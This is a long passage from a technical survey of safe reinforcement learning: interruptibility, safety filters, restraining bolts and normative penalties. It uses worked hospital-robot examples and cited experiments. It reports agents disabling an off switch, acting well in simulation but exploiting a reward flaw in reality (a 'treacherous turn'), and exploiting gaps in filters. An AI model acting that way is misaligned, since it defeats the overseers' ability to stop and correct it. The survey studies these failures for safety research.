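| Algorithm | Task chosen | Choice in simulation | Choice in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit, but aborted | −2.6 |
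| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit, but aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Real | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa repeatedly ran into the supervisor's check. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervised task because of the state incentive. The evolution strategy behaved well in simulation but exploited the flaw in the reward when acting in reality, although it needed far more training data to learn to do so. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent deliberately does worse in some situations so that its overseer lets it proceed where more is at stake. They consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

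Langlois and Everitt also used two existing grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may permanently stop the agent on its way to a goal, unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. By the end of training, agents using empirical Sarsa or the evolution strategy pressed the button, and those using Q-learning or virtual Sarsa did not. However, individual virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth during training between pressing the button and leaving it alone. Langlois and Everitt think a fixed learning rate probably caused this.

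In the other grid world, a bottle of whisky stands on the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards random moves replace 90% of the agent's choices. The algorithms that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, while the two that had disabled the switch avoided it. An algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores damage to itself, for the same reason. A hospital robot trained with such an algorithm might not learn to correct for a worn wheel that keeps turning it left.

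These worlds are tiny and the algorithms stored their values in tables, so the experiments mainly confirm that the theory describes the algorithms correctly. They give little indication of how a large neural network would respond.

### When is an agent safely interruptible?

Orseau and Armstrong had proved part of this result five years earlier. They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training leave no lasting bias, so that it eventually acts as well as an agent that expects no further interruptions. They pointed out that this is easy to achieve by training the agent first and interrupting it afterwards. It is harder when the agent has to keep learning while people interrupt it.

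They describe an interruption as a temporary change of policy:

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\, \pi^{\text{stop}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\, \pi(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi^{\text{stop}}$ is the behaviour imposed on the agent, such as halting, and $I(s)$, a number between 0 and 1, expresses whether the agent should be interrupted in state $s$. The factor $\theta_t$ caps the probability of an interruption. It must stay below 1 at first and approach 1 over time. Both $I$ and $\theta_t$ are part of the agent. Their product is the probability that the agent switches to $\pi^{\text{stop}}$ once somebody has pressed the stop button, not the probability that somebody presses it.

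Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa, which updates on the executed next action, is not. Their modified version, Safe-Sarsa, is safely interruptible because its update draws the next action from the uninterrupted policy, as virtual Sarsa does. Langlois and Everitt extended the result to overrides of any form.

The proof for Q-learning assumes bounded rewards and a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. The agent must explore less and less over time but, even when subject to interruptions, still take every action in every state infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy, without learning values, can always be made safely interruptible.

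### Actions that the filter always blocks

A permanent ban makes infinite exploration impossible. If the filter always blocks the corridor, the robot never observes what happens there, so neither convergence proof applies. Langlois and Everitt note that even a policy that explores randomly may fail to try everything, because the override can cancel its attempts.

The corridor is worth 40 to the hospital's robot and the detour 34. Suppose the filter turns every attempt at the corridor into the detour, and Q-learning records the action that the robot carries out. The detour's value then converges to 34, while the corridor's value never changes from wherever it started:

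- A robot that learned before the ban keeps its estimate of 40 and proposes the corridor on every trip.
- A new robot whose estimates all start at 0 soon prefers the detour. It seems to have learned the rule, but it has merely never discovered the short cut.
- A new robot whose estimates start at 100, which programmers sometimes do to encourage exploration, proposes the corridor for ever. The maximum in the update also passes the false 100 back to earlier states, so the robot overvalues every route to the junction.

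Under a permanent ban, the starting values determine whether a Q-learning agent seems to ignore the filter or obey it. If the agent uses a neural network, its estimate for the corridor can drift as the network learns about other actions, but the agent still gets no evidence about the corridor itself. Markgraf and colleagues similarly point out that value networks trained only on safe actions learn no meaningful approximation for other actions.

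Orseau and Armstrong avoid this problem by keeping $\theta_t$ below 1. One of their schedules sets it to $1 - c'/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state. With $c' = 1$, the filter would be off on about 200 of the first 10,000 visits to the junction. Another sets it to $1 - c'/\log t$ after $t$ steps. With the same $c'$, the agent still has a 7% chance of ignoring a call to stop after a million steps. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses similar schedules for groups of agents and describes convergence as "really slow", because the schedules have to allow for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step.

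A hospital that never wants its robot in the corridor cannot use any of these schedules on the robot itself. Engineers could let the blocked action through in a simulator instead, if they have one that is accurate enough.

### Which action goes into the training data

When the robot proposes the corridor and the filter sends it along the detour, the program records the step for learning. The record contains the old state, an action, the reward and the new state. The action can be the one the robot proposed or the one it carried out.

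If the program stores the executed action, the experience counts towards the detour, and the corridor's estimate stays at 40. If it stores the proposed action, the experience counts towards the corridor. With a learning rate of 0.5, the corridor's estimate then falls from 40 to 37, then 35.5, then 34.75, and approaches 34. This estimate now reflects what happens when the robot proposes the corridor, including the filter's correction. Q-learning therefore treats the filter as part of the environment only if the program stores the proposed action.

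Langlois and Everitt suggest using this to solve the whisky problem. If the program recorded the agent's choices before the whisky scrambled them, Q-learning would learn how much drinking reduces the agent's reward. An override can be treated as part of the environment only when it depends on the current state and what the policy chooses there, which rules out a supervisor who tests the whole policy in simulation.

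In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) gave a robot one policy for the task and another that takes over when a learned estimate of the risk is too high. When the recovery policy takes over, they store the action the task policy proposed. They feared that if they stored the recovery policy's action instead, the task policy might keep proposing the same unsafe actions without learning what they lead to.

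Of the 21 comparable methods that Krasowski and colleagues tabulate, 15 also train on the action the policy chose. Six of those 15 add a penalty when the filter steps in, and four use masks, so the policy can only choose permitted actions anyway. Only two of the 21 methods, including the shield by Alshiekh and colleagues, store the executed action alone.

Krasowski and colleagues also compared the options on a simulated quadrotor, running each of five learning algorithms ten times. Storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. That reward was higher than the average for agents without a filter. Storing the executed action seemed to help only when the filter picked the closest safe action, and it lowered performance when the filter substituted a random safe one.

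Whether an agent's learning accounts for the filter depends on more than which action it stores. An agent that stores executed actions still accounts for the filter if it leaves blocked actions out of the maximum over action values, which is how Krasowski and colleagues describe Q-learning with a mask. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal values are the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or as part of the policy.

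*SEVI* (2026), a method for training on real robots, replaces risky actions only as the robot carries them out and leaves the task policy's objective unchanged. The replacements may still affect what the policy learns, depending on the details of the update.

### Algorithms that learn a policy directly

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the probabilities of actions, making an action more likely if high rewards followed it. This works only if the policy chose that action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore write that on-policy methods must store the action the policy proposed, whereas off-policy methods may store either that action or the filter's replacement and treat the filter as an expert to learn from.

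Langlois and Everitt included one such method, REINFORCE, in a test with three levers that pay 1, 0 and −1. The less the policy favoured a lever, the more likely the override was to pull it. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa still favoured the best lever and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst lever and earned 0.55. REINFORCE earned −0.54, less than the algorithms that ignored the override. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to later work.

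Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, address the problem for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. In their set-up, a recovery controller takes over whenever a walking robot leaves a region that engineers consider safe, and may keep control for many steps. If PPO treats those steps as the policy's own, each update pulls the policy towards the recovery controller's behaviour. Their correction leaves the controller's actions out of the update but keeps the rewards:

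$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t \mathbb{1}[s_t \in M]\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\, R\Big].$$

$M$ is the set of states where the policy is in control, $\theta$ now stands for the policy's parameters, and $R$ is the total reward, including what the robot earned under the recovery controller. The paper proves that this estimate is correct on average for the return with the overrides in place.

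Daneshmand and colleagues also think that storing proposed actions biases an on-policy method, which contradicts Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. They may disagree less than it seems. If the stored proposal is a fresh sample from the current policy and the recovery controller ignores it, the proposal cannot affect what happens next, so its contribution to the update averages to zero and adds only noise. Storing the recovery controller's action does cause bias.

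In three simulated walking tasks, their full method, which has several other components, caused 21 to about 255 times fewer falls in training than standard PPO and reached at least as high a final reward. It is an adaptive learner, because it maximises the return the robot gets with the overrides on. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, it has a reason to avoid states where the controller takes over. The engineers want that here, because the robot is about to fall in those states.

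### Ignoring the filter or exploiting its gaps

Both responses have drawbacks. A learner that ignores the filter has no incentive to work against it, but it can perform very poorly under the filter, as the score of −2.6 in the supervisor game shows. How much performance it loses depends on what the filter substitutes. The hospital's robot still earns 34 if the filter sends it along the detour, but the robot at the banned door never reached its goal.

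A learner that adapts avoids this loss, but it also finds any gap in the filter that increases its reward. Suppose the corridor has a side door that the filter does not cover, and the route through it takes 12 steps and is worth 38. A robot that still values the main entrance at 40 keeps proposing it, ends up on the detour, and uses the side door only by accident. A robot that adapts learns that the main entrance yields 34 and the side door 38, so it takes the side door and breaks the rule on every trip. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which a learner defeated a learned filter.

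The comparison is different when the filter fails at random. Suppose there is no side door, but the filter misses 1% of attempts to enter the corridor. The robot that ignores the filter tries every time, so it gets through on about 10 trips in 1,000. For a robot that adapts, proposing the corridor is worth $0.01 \times 40 + 0.99 \times 34 = 34.06$, slightly more than the detour, so it also keeps trying. A penalty of 0.1 for each correction lowers this to 33.96, so the robot stops trying and the violations end, although the filter is no better. The same penalty doesn't affect the robot's use of the side door, because the filter never corrects it there.

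A perfect filter, as Oh and colleagues define it, would remove much of the problem because the agent cannot leave the safe set whatever it learns. Adapting can therefore only lead to better behaviour within the rule. The agent may still steer towards states where the filter intervenes less, but those states are also safe.

"Without gaps" is a demanding condition, though, because it has to hold in every situation a learner might reach in search of reward, including ones no earlier policy visited. The model behind the filter must also include the filter's own sensors, power supply and off switch. In the grid world with the button, the agent disabled the supervision with an ordinary move that no rule forbade. A shield computed from a model that counted a disabled switch as a failure would have blocked that move. The filter also enforces only the rule as written. If the hospital bans the corridor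 to keep the operating theatres quiet, a robot that adapts may find an equally noisy route past them that the ban doesn't mention.

The hospital could also store different actions for different kinds of override. It could store the proposed action when the routine filter corrects a route, so that the robot learns to plan around the ban. It could store the executed action and use Q-learning when a nurse presses the emergency stop, so that the robot does not learn to avoid nurses. Langlois and Everitt recommend choosing in this way which interventions count as part of the environment, but they did not test an agent with both arrangements. The nurses would also have to let the robot pass sometimes, since it learns nothing about a move that somebody always stops.

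## Can a constraint be attached through reward without touching the learning algorithm?

A learning agent may adapt to exploit gaps in a filter, but its owner can also take advantage of this adaptability by teaching it a rule. The restraining bolt, named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, does this by giving the agent extra reward for following the rule.

### What the bolt detects and what the agent receives

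De Giacomo and colleagues assume that the agent and the authority imposing the rule describe the world in different terms. Suppose the hospital wants a robot to disinfect its wheels after it has been in the isolation ward and before it returns to the pharmacy. The robot's description of the world contains only its position and load. The bolt has its own sensors, such as tags at the ward door and the disinfection station.

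The hospital writes the rule in linear temporal logic on finite traces, a version of the shield's logic for histories that come to an end:

$$G\big(\text{isolation} \rightarrow (\neg\text{pharmacy}\;\, U\;\, \text{disinfected})\big).$$

The operator $U$ means "until". After any visit to the isolation ward, the robot must stay out of the pharmacy until it has disinfected its wheels, and it must disinfect them before the trip ends. Because every trip ends, the logic can also express duties such as "the robot must eventually deliver the medicine", which the method for computing shields does not cover. De Giacomo and colleagues also allow a more expressive logic that adds regular expressions.

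Software translates the formula into an automaton, which here has three states: the robot is clean, is contaminated, or has broken the rule. "Clean" is an accepting state, meaning the history so far satisfies the formula. After each step, the bolt updates the automaton from its own sensor readings and sends the agent the automaton's current state and any extra reward. The agent does not receive these readings.

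The robot needs the automaton's state because its position at the pharmacy door is the same whether or not its wheels are clean. With $m$ rules, the agent learns in the enlarged state space

$$S' = Q_1 \times \dots \times Q_m \times S,$$

where $S$ contains the agent's original states and $Q_i$ the states of the $i$th automaton. Its reward becomes

$$R'(q,s,a,q',s') = R(s,a,s') + \sum_{i:\; q'_i \in \text{Acc}_i} r_i,$$

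where $\text{Acc}_i$ is the set of accepting states and $r_i$ the payment for rule $i$. As written, the bolt pays at every step that ends in an accepting state. The formula can also include a signal that the episode is over, so that the bolt pays only once, at the end.

### A gap in the proof

De Giacomo and colleagues offer a proof that an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning can find the best policy for this combined problem. The argument has three steps:

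1. Put the agent's features $s$ and the bolt's features $\ell$ together in one process. The next values of both depend on $s$, $\ell$ and the action, while the reward depends on the whole history.
2. Add the automaton states $q$. They record everything about the past that affects the reward, so the triples $(q,s,\ell)$ form an ordinary MDP.
3. Remove $\ell$, which the agent cannot observe. What remains is $(q,s)$.

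The third step relies on the equation

$$P(q',s',\ell' \mid q,s,\ell,a) = P(q',s',\ell' \mid q,s,a).$$

The reason given is that the new automaton state $q'$ follows from $q$ and $\ell'$, without any need for $\ell$. That is correct for $q'$, but $s'$ and $\ell'$ may themselves depend on $\ell$, and the set-up in the first step explicitly allows this. The step therefore needs a further assumption. It would be enough if the hidden features had no influence on what the agent observes next:

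$$P(q',s' \mid q,s,\ell,a) = P(q',s' \mid q,s,a).$$

The hospital robot illustrates what goes wrong otherwise. From the junction, the corridor is worth 40 and the detour 34. Suppose the corridor is now forbidden only during operations, and the bolt adds a reward of 10 at the end of each trip that obeys this rule. A lamp over the theatre door, which the bolt can detect but the robot cannot, shows whether an operation is under way. Operations are under way during half the trips, and on those trips the robot starts from the surgical store instead of the pharmacy.

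| Choice at the junction | Lamp off | Lamp on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Detour | 44 | 44 | 44 |

The automaton is in the same state whenever the robot reaches the junction, because the robot has not yet broken the rule. A robot that knows only this state and its position does best by always taking the corridor, and it disturbs every operation. A robot that also remembered where it started could take the corridor only when the lamp was off, for an average of 47. This contradicts the theorem's claim that such memory cannot help, so the theorem is false without the extra assumption.

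This is a general problem with leaving information out of a state. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the omission can make both transitions and rewards depend on the history. In an example from *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025), an agent in a corridor gets the same observation whether or not it has picked up a key, but going up takes it to the next room only if it has. Otherwise, it stays where it is.

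An automaton can also fix the problem. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) points out that when an agent's observations are not enough to predict what comes next, adding the state of a suitable automaton may make them sufficient. The hospital could add a second formula, "the lamp is on at the last step", with a reward of zero. Its automaton changes state whenever the lamp does, so the robot would learn to take the detour during operations. But the hospital would first have to notice that the robot needs this information, and the bolt would no longer hide the lamp from the robot.

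### One bolt on two agents

In the arcade game Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. De Giacomo and colleagues added the rule that the agent must clear the columns of bricks from left to right. They attached the same type of bolt to two agents, one that could only move the paddle and one that could also fire at the bricks. Both learned to follow the order, with different policies.

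Sapientino is an educational game in which a small robot visits coloured cells on a 5×7 grid and beeps to announce each visit. The rules required it to visit cells of each colour, taking the colours in a fixed order. The robot's own features gave only its position and heading, while the bolt detected the colours and beeps.

The third test was a simulated cocktail party with two guests. The service robot could learn by itself to bring someone an item, but it could not tell people apart or remember who had received what. The bolt tracked each guest's identity, age and items received, and its rule was that the robot should serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors.

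| Task | Agent | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4×6 bricks | Moves and fires | 5 minutes |
| Breakout, 4×5 bricks | Moves only | 1 hour |
| Sapientino, two cells per colour | Moves in four directions | 3 minutes |
| Sapientino, three cells per colour | Turns and drives | 1 hour |
| Cocktail party | Service robot | 3 minutes |

All the agents learned with the same algorithm, a version of Sarsa that adds up the rewards of 100 steps before it relies on its own estimates. De Giacomo and colleagues set each time limit long enough for the agent to always find a policy that followed the rule. The tests therefore show that agents can learn from a bolt, but they give little evidence of how often learning fails within a fixed time.

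The proof's missing assumption holds in two of the three games. In Sapientino, a cell's position determines its colour. In the party game, guests sit in fixed places, so position also determines their age. If a child and an adult swapped seats after training, the robot could not detect the change before serving the wrong drink.

The assumption fails in Breakout because the agent knows where the paddle and the ball are but not which bricks are left, and a ball that reaches a brick's place bounces only if the brick is still there. The automaton tracks the columns cleared so far, which gives the agent some information about the remaining bricks but doesn't fully identify them. The agents learned anyway, perhaps because keeping the paddle under the ball is good play whichever bricks remain. Adding up real rewards over many steps also makes an algorithm less sensitive to hidden information.

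During training, the software started a new episode as soon as the agent could no longer satisfy the rule. An agent that broke the rule lost both the bolt's reward and all the ordinary reward it could have earned in the rest of the game. Some of the obedience probably came from this cut-off rather than from the bolt. A hospital robot that breaks a rule would normally continue its trip, so it would not lose its remaining ordinary reward in this way.

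### What stays the same and what changes

The learning algorithm, the agent's actions and its original sensors stay the same. In *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020) write that the agent needs only one additional variable, such as an integer, to receive the state of any bolt. They gave each of two agents ten tasks that involved collecting resources and using tools in a game resembling Minecraft. The agent that moved in four directions learned the tasks in 5 minutes, and the one that had to turn and drive took 15 minutes.

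The inputs, the rewards and the policy all change. If the robot distinguished 500 combinations of position and load, the disinfection rule would triple that to 1,500, and the robot would have to learn a value for every action in each. A trained neural network has no input for the extra variable unless its designers reserved one. Even then, the robot would have to learn how the variable should affect its choices.

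The agent also breaks the rule while it is learning, since it discovers the bolt's rewards by trial and error. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore assume that it learns in a simulator. The simulator must reproduce the bolt's sensors as well as the robot's, and the hospital probably doesn't have one that does.

The bolt itself is easier to reuse. In *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020), an expert agent performs a task and marks its own attempts as good or bad. A program then builds an automaton that accepts the good attempts and rejects the bad ones, and puts it into a bolt for another agent. In Breakout, the expert could shoot while the learner could only hit the ball, and in the Minecraft game, the expert could teleport while the learner had to walk. The learners still learned the expert's task, although nobody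 specified how the two agents' actions or sensors corresponded, but each new agent had to train with the bolt.

### Obedience at a price

Like a penalty, a bolt's reward works only if it outweighs what the agent gives up by complying. For a permanent ban on the corridor, that is 6 points per trip. Suppose the hospital sets the bolt's reward at 10 points per trip, and the manufacturer's next model loses 2 points per step instead of 1. Taking the shorter route through the corridor then saves 12 points, so the new robot learns to take it even with the same bolt attached.

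De Giacomo and colleagues say that using the bolt requires knowing the order of magnitude of the agent's rewards, but they leave the exact scaling outside the paper's scope. They do not guarantee that the agent will comply, even after training, and they note that some rules are impossible for it to satisfy.

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) compared penalising a violation with ruling it out. A simulated robot arm had to push a cube across a 3×3 grid whose central cell was normally off limits. The robot planned each push with a learned model of how the cube would move. One version ignored this rule. A second could break it, but with a penalty equal to half a cell's width of progress. A third discarded every push it predicted would break the rule. Each version ran 400 times.

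| Treatment of illegal pushes | Reached the goal | Kept the whole cube out of the forbidden cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Priced | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Discarded | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The version with a reward penalty broke the rule more often and finished its task more often, as expected with a moderate penalty. A higher penalty would probably have made it behave more like the third version. Discarding illegal pushes did not bring full compliance either, mainly because the model sometimes mispredicted where the cube would end up. A version given the cube's exact position complied with the laws in 93% of its runs.

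*Preemptive Restraining Bolts* (2023) introduces a bolt that keeps the separate sensors but, instead of adding rewards, blocks actions according to what has happened so far. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, prove that an agent trained under such a mask can learn any optimal policy that satisfies the constraints, and that the masks can express the same rules as shields. Blocking actions guarantees compliance however the manufacturer scales the rewards, provided the sensors are correct. But it loses the original bolt's main advantage, that nothing has to come between the agent's choice and its action.

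### Why later bolts punish instead of reward

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024) that rewarding an agent for obeying a norm can also reward it for merely staying in the game. Many norms apply only under a condition. An agent satisfies "Do not take wood from trees" at every step when it is nowhere near a tree, so a bolt that gives a reward for each compliant step rewards those steps too.

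Their example is a small version of the merchant game. The merchant earns 50 points for collecting wood or ore and 100 for each load it sells at the market. It starts in a dangerous area, with a rock and a tree beyond it. The bolt gives a reward of $r$ for every step at which the merchant has taken no wood, and the discount factor is 0.9.

For obeying to be better than taking the wood, the payment must make up for the 50 points for collecting it and the 100 for selling it six steps later:

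$$r > 50 + 100 \cdot 0.9^6 \approx 103.1.$$

But the merchant can also remain in the dangerous area and make 15 futile attempts to escape, which costs it 50 points at the end and earns $r$ at every step. The trip to the market is over sooner, so it brings fewer payments. It is the better choice only if

$$r < \frac{50 + 100 \cdot 0.9^8 + 50 \cdot 0.9^{13}}{0.9^8\,(1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^4)} \approx 60.0.$$

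No payment satisfies both conditions. In their experiments, Neufeld and colleagues saw agents go round in circles to collect more rewards.

Their remedy is the normative restraining bolt, which describes the violation and subtracts $r$ when it occurs. With $F$ for "at some step", the formula is now

$$F(\text{tree} \wedge \text{extract}).$$

The penalty must still exceed 103.1 to deter the merchant from taking wood. The upper limit disappears, because waiting in the dangerous area no longer earns anything.

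A single reward at the end of the trip, which De Giacomo and colleagues' version permits, would also stop this kind of stalling. In the example, a reward of more than about 194 on arrival at the market would be enough. However, an agent that had broken the rule once would already have lost this reward, so it would have no further reason to obey.

To penalise every violation, Neufeld and colleagues return their automaton to an earlier state after each one. In one test, they penalised the merchant by 5 for entering a dangerous area and by 120 for violating a contrary-to-duty obligation to surrender its goods when attacked there. The road forced the merchant through one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods. It then avoided a second dangerous area that it could have crossed to collect more resources. Without the reset, it would not have been penalised for entering the second area.

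A permission cancels a penalty. The merchant loses 100 points for taking wood, but a second formula gives back 100 if the merchant has no wood yet, so it learns to take wood exactly once. In a third test, a 50-point penalty for missing a deadline led the merchant to choose a shorter, less profitable route to reach the market before sunset. The merchant trained for 5,000 episodes under each set of norms. Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties by trial and error, which becomes hard when norms conflict.

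### Calculating the penalties

The ordered normative restraining bolt replaces this guesswork with a ranking of the norms. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) defines the target as a policy that first minimises violations of the most important norm. Violations of the second norm then decide between policies that tie on the first, and so on down the ranking, with the agent's own task last.

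The agent learns a separate value function for each norm. $Q_i(x,a)$ is minus the expected discounted number of violations of norm $i$, where $x$ combines the agent's state with the states of all the automata. $Q_R(x,a)$ is the expected return from the ordinary task. The agent picks the action that maximises

$$Q_R(x,a) + \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(x,a).$$

Before training, a program computes the penalty weights $w_i$. It first uses convex hull value iteration to find every policy that would be optimal for some set of positive weights, along with each policy's expected reward and expected violations of each norm. It then selects the policy that best fits the ranking and solves a linear program to find the smallest weights that make this policy score higher than all the others.

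In the main case study, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, keep out of dangerous areas. The only way to the market led through one such area. When the merchant was only banned from dangerous areas, it circled near its home until time ran out, so penalties can lead to stalling too. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area, reached the market on time, and avoided a second one that would have led to more resources.

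The calculated weights were 15.5 for the deadline and 57.5 for avoiding danger. The deadline is the more important norm but has the smaller weight, probably because the merchant already has a reason to go to the market, where it sells its goods, while it can collect extra resources by entering danger. A weight therefore depends on what the agent would gain from a violation, which makes it hard to guess from the norm's importance. For the norms about danger and surrendering goods, the program calculated weights of 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half the penalties of 5 and 120 that the researchers had chosen by hand.

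The calculation for the main case took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. In the worst case, the number of policies to compare grows exponentially with the number of states, and each automaton multiplies the number of states. Standard value iteration also requires the environment's transition probabilities. The original bolt did not need a model of the environment, so this version is less separate from the agent's world. Neufeld and colleagues call the computational demands steep, and their method so far works only for values stored in tables.

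The guarantee covers the discounted number of violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations 20 steps away count as 0.24 of an immediate violation, so an agent might prefer two later violations to one now. An owner who cares equally about violations whenever they occur would need a discount factor close to 1.

Alcaraz describes a related design by Neufeld that does without weights, using one value function for reward and one for expected violations. The agent keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the most rewarding of these, so no reward can outweigh a violation. But learned estimates contain errors, and in a strict ranking a spurious difference of 0.001 violations overrides any difference in reward.

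### Switching norms on and off

Neufeld and colleagues write that a separate value function for each norm lets an owner suspend a norm without retraining, by setting its weight to zero, and restore it later. The linear program may have to be run again, but the computationally intensive search for policies does not.

The test banned the merchant from taking wood, and the program calculated a penalty of 88.1 for doing so. After 15 steps, a permission to take the first piece of wood came into force and cancelled the penalty. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second once the permission applied, and then obeyed the ban again.

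This kind of switch works only for norms that somebody anticipated, because the agent must already have learned a value function for the norm in the same environment, with the norm's automaton among its inputs. If the hospital adds a rule later, the robot has to learn a value function for it before the switch can be used.

A subtler problem is that suspending a norm makes the other value functions inaccurate. They predict what will happen if the agent takes one action and then follows the policy it learned with all the norms in force, which it no longer does.

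Suppose the hospital's ban applies to a door one step inside the corridor, with a weight of 10. At the door, going through gives a return of 41, or 31 after the penalty, while turning back and taking the detour gives 33. The trained robot would turn back, which makes entering the corridor from the junction worth 32. The detour is worth 34, so the robot takes it.

The hospital now suspends the ban. The corridor is worth 40 again, but the stored value at the junction is still 32 because it is based on the robot turning back at the door, so the robot keeps taking the detour. If somebody placed it in front of the door, it would compare 41 with 33 and go through.

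The old values are still useful. Without the suspended norm, the weighted sum is exactly the value of the old policy under the remaining norms. By the policy improvement theorem, choosing the best action according to these values gives a policy at least as good as the old one, though it may fall well short of the best, as the robot does by 6 points. Further learning with the norm switched off would correct the values, provided the robot sometimes tries the corridor. Restoring the norm with its original weight introduces no error, because the stored values were learned for that combination.

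The merchant test is an easy case for the method. A permission to take wood matters mainly when the merchant is standing at a tree, so changing that one decision gives most of the benefit. The merchant could not plan for the permission before it came into force. If it were at a tree on step 14, the weighted sum would give it no reason to wait one more step.

The preliminary search finds the best policy for every set of positive weights, so an agent that took its new policy from those results could switch correctly after a suspension, without any loss. Neufeld and colleagues use the search only to choose the weights, and for larger problems it would take too much computation to run.

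Planning with a model is another way to avoid stale values, because the agent works out its future again at each step. In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues inserted a rule after three steps that required the robot arm to return the cube to its starting cell. The arm did so in 329 of 400 runs without retraining. The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, but the planner took 12.5 seconds per push.

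## Does an external constraint still hold when the agent is given a new task?

A restraining bolt's penalty has to outweigh what the agent would gain by breaking the rule, and that gain changes with the task. A safety filter blocks a forbidden action regardless of the reward. If the hospital's robot has been carrying medicines and now has to collect laundry too, the filter that keeps it out of the corridor may not need to change.

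Engineers can reuse a filter for a new task only if the world still responds to the robot's actions in the same way and the same states are still forbidden. If they derive the filter from these two things alone, it works with any task policy.

### Why the goal drops out of the calculation

Oh and colleagues define a safety-critical problem by six components: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the failure set, the reward and the discount factor. The first four alone determine the largest safe set, and therefore which actions a perfect filter permits. The reward and the discount factor matter only when the agent then looks for the most rewarding policy among those that stay in the safe set. For example, a braking filter for a car depends on the car's speed, its distance from the wall and the strength of its brakes, but not on its destination.

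An agent can therefore learn a second task from scratch with the first task's filter still in place, and its early mistakes will not break the rule.

### Staying safe without finishing the task

However, the filter doesn't guarantee that the agent can complete the new task. Suppose the hospital wants the robot to deliver blood to a recovery room whose only door opens onto the forbidden corridor. The filter still keeps the robot out of the corridor, so the robot never arrives. Retraining doesn't help, because no policy that obeys the ban can reach the room. On a laundry run to another floor, the same ban doesn't affect performance. How much a rule lowers performance on one task is therefore a poor guide to how much it will on the next.

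Many filters also block more than the rule requires, and a new task can expose this. For example, engineers might have accepted a small safe set that excludes a whole wing because the robot didn't need to enter it to deliver medicine. No one would notice the restriction until the robot had to collect laundry there.

Even when the new goal is reachable, the filter's corrections can disrupt the policy. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes this for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. These policies usually learn by imitating demonstrations. A filter can push the robot into a position that no demonstration covered, and the policy has not learned how to continue from there. The paper proposes using a fixed number of demonstrations to show varied ways of doing the task instead of repeating one way.

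### What a new task changes besides the goal

A new job rarely changes only the reward. It can also affect each of the four components that determine the filter.

Rain on the road changes the transition probabilities. The filter in the earlier example assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s². If a wet road halves this to 2.5 m/s², stopping from 10 m/s takes 20 m instead of 10. The filter still lets the car get within 10 m of the wall at that speed, so even with full braking the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s. A new task can also change the transition probabilities. If a robot's brakes supply a fixed force, carrying a load of wet laundry that doubles its total mass halves its deceleration.

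The filter can fail to protect against new hazards because the failure set contains only what someone put into it. Suppose the laundry route passes an MRI scanner, whose magnet attracts steel. The hospital's specification bans only the corridor, so the filter lets a steel robot drive up to the magnet.

New actions and tools can defeat a filter that was complete when engineers built it. If the hospital fits the robot with an arm for loading laundry, the robot can use it to push a trolley into the corridor while staying outside, and a filter that checks only the robot's own position allows this. A filter that forbids listed actions and permits the rest lets every new action through, while one that permits only actions engineers have checked blocks new ones until somebody extends the model.

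Finally, the sensors or labels may no longer correctly identify what the constraint forbids. If the hospital moves its operating theatres to another floor and nobody updates the robot's map, the filter will still enforce the constraint in what is now an ordinary corridor, but not when the robot drives past the new theatres.

### Early experiments with learned constraints

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups tried to learn a constraint on one task and enforce it on others. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a safety critic, a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure later. It learns only from a signal that a failure has occurred, for example that the robot has fallen over:

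$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1 - I(s)\big)\, \gamma_{\text{safe}}\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big].$$

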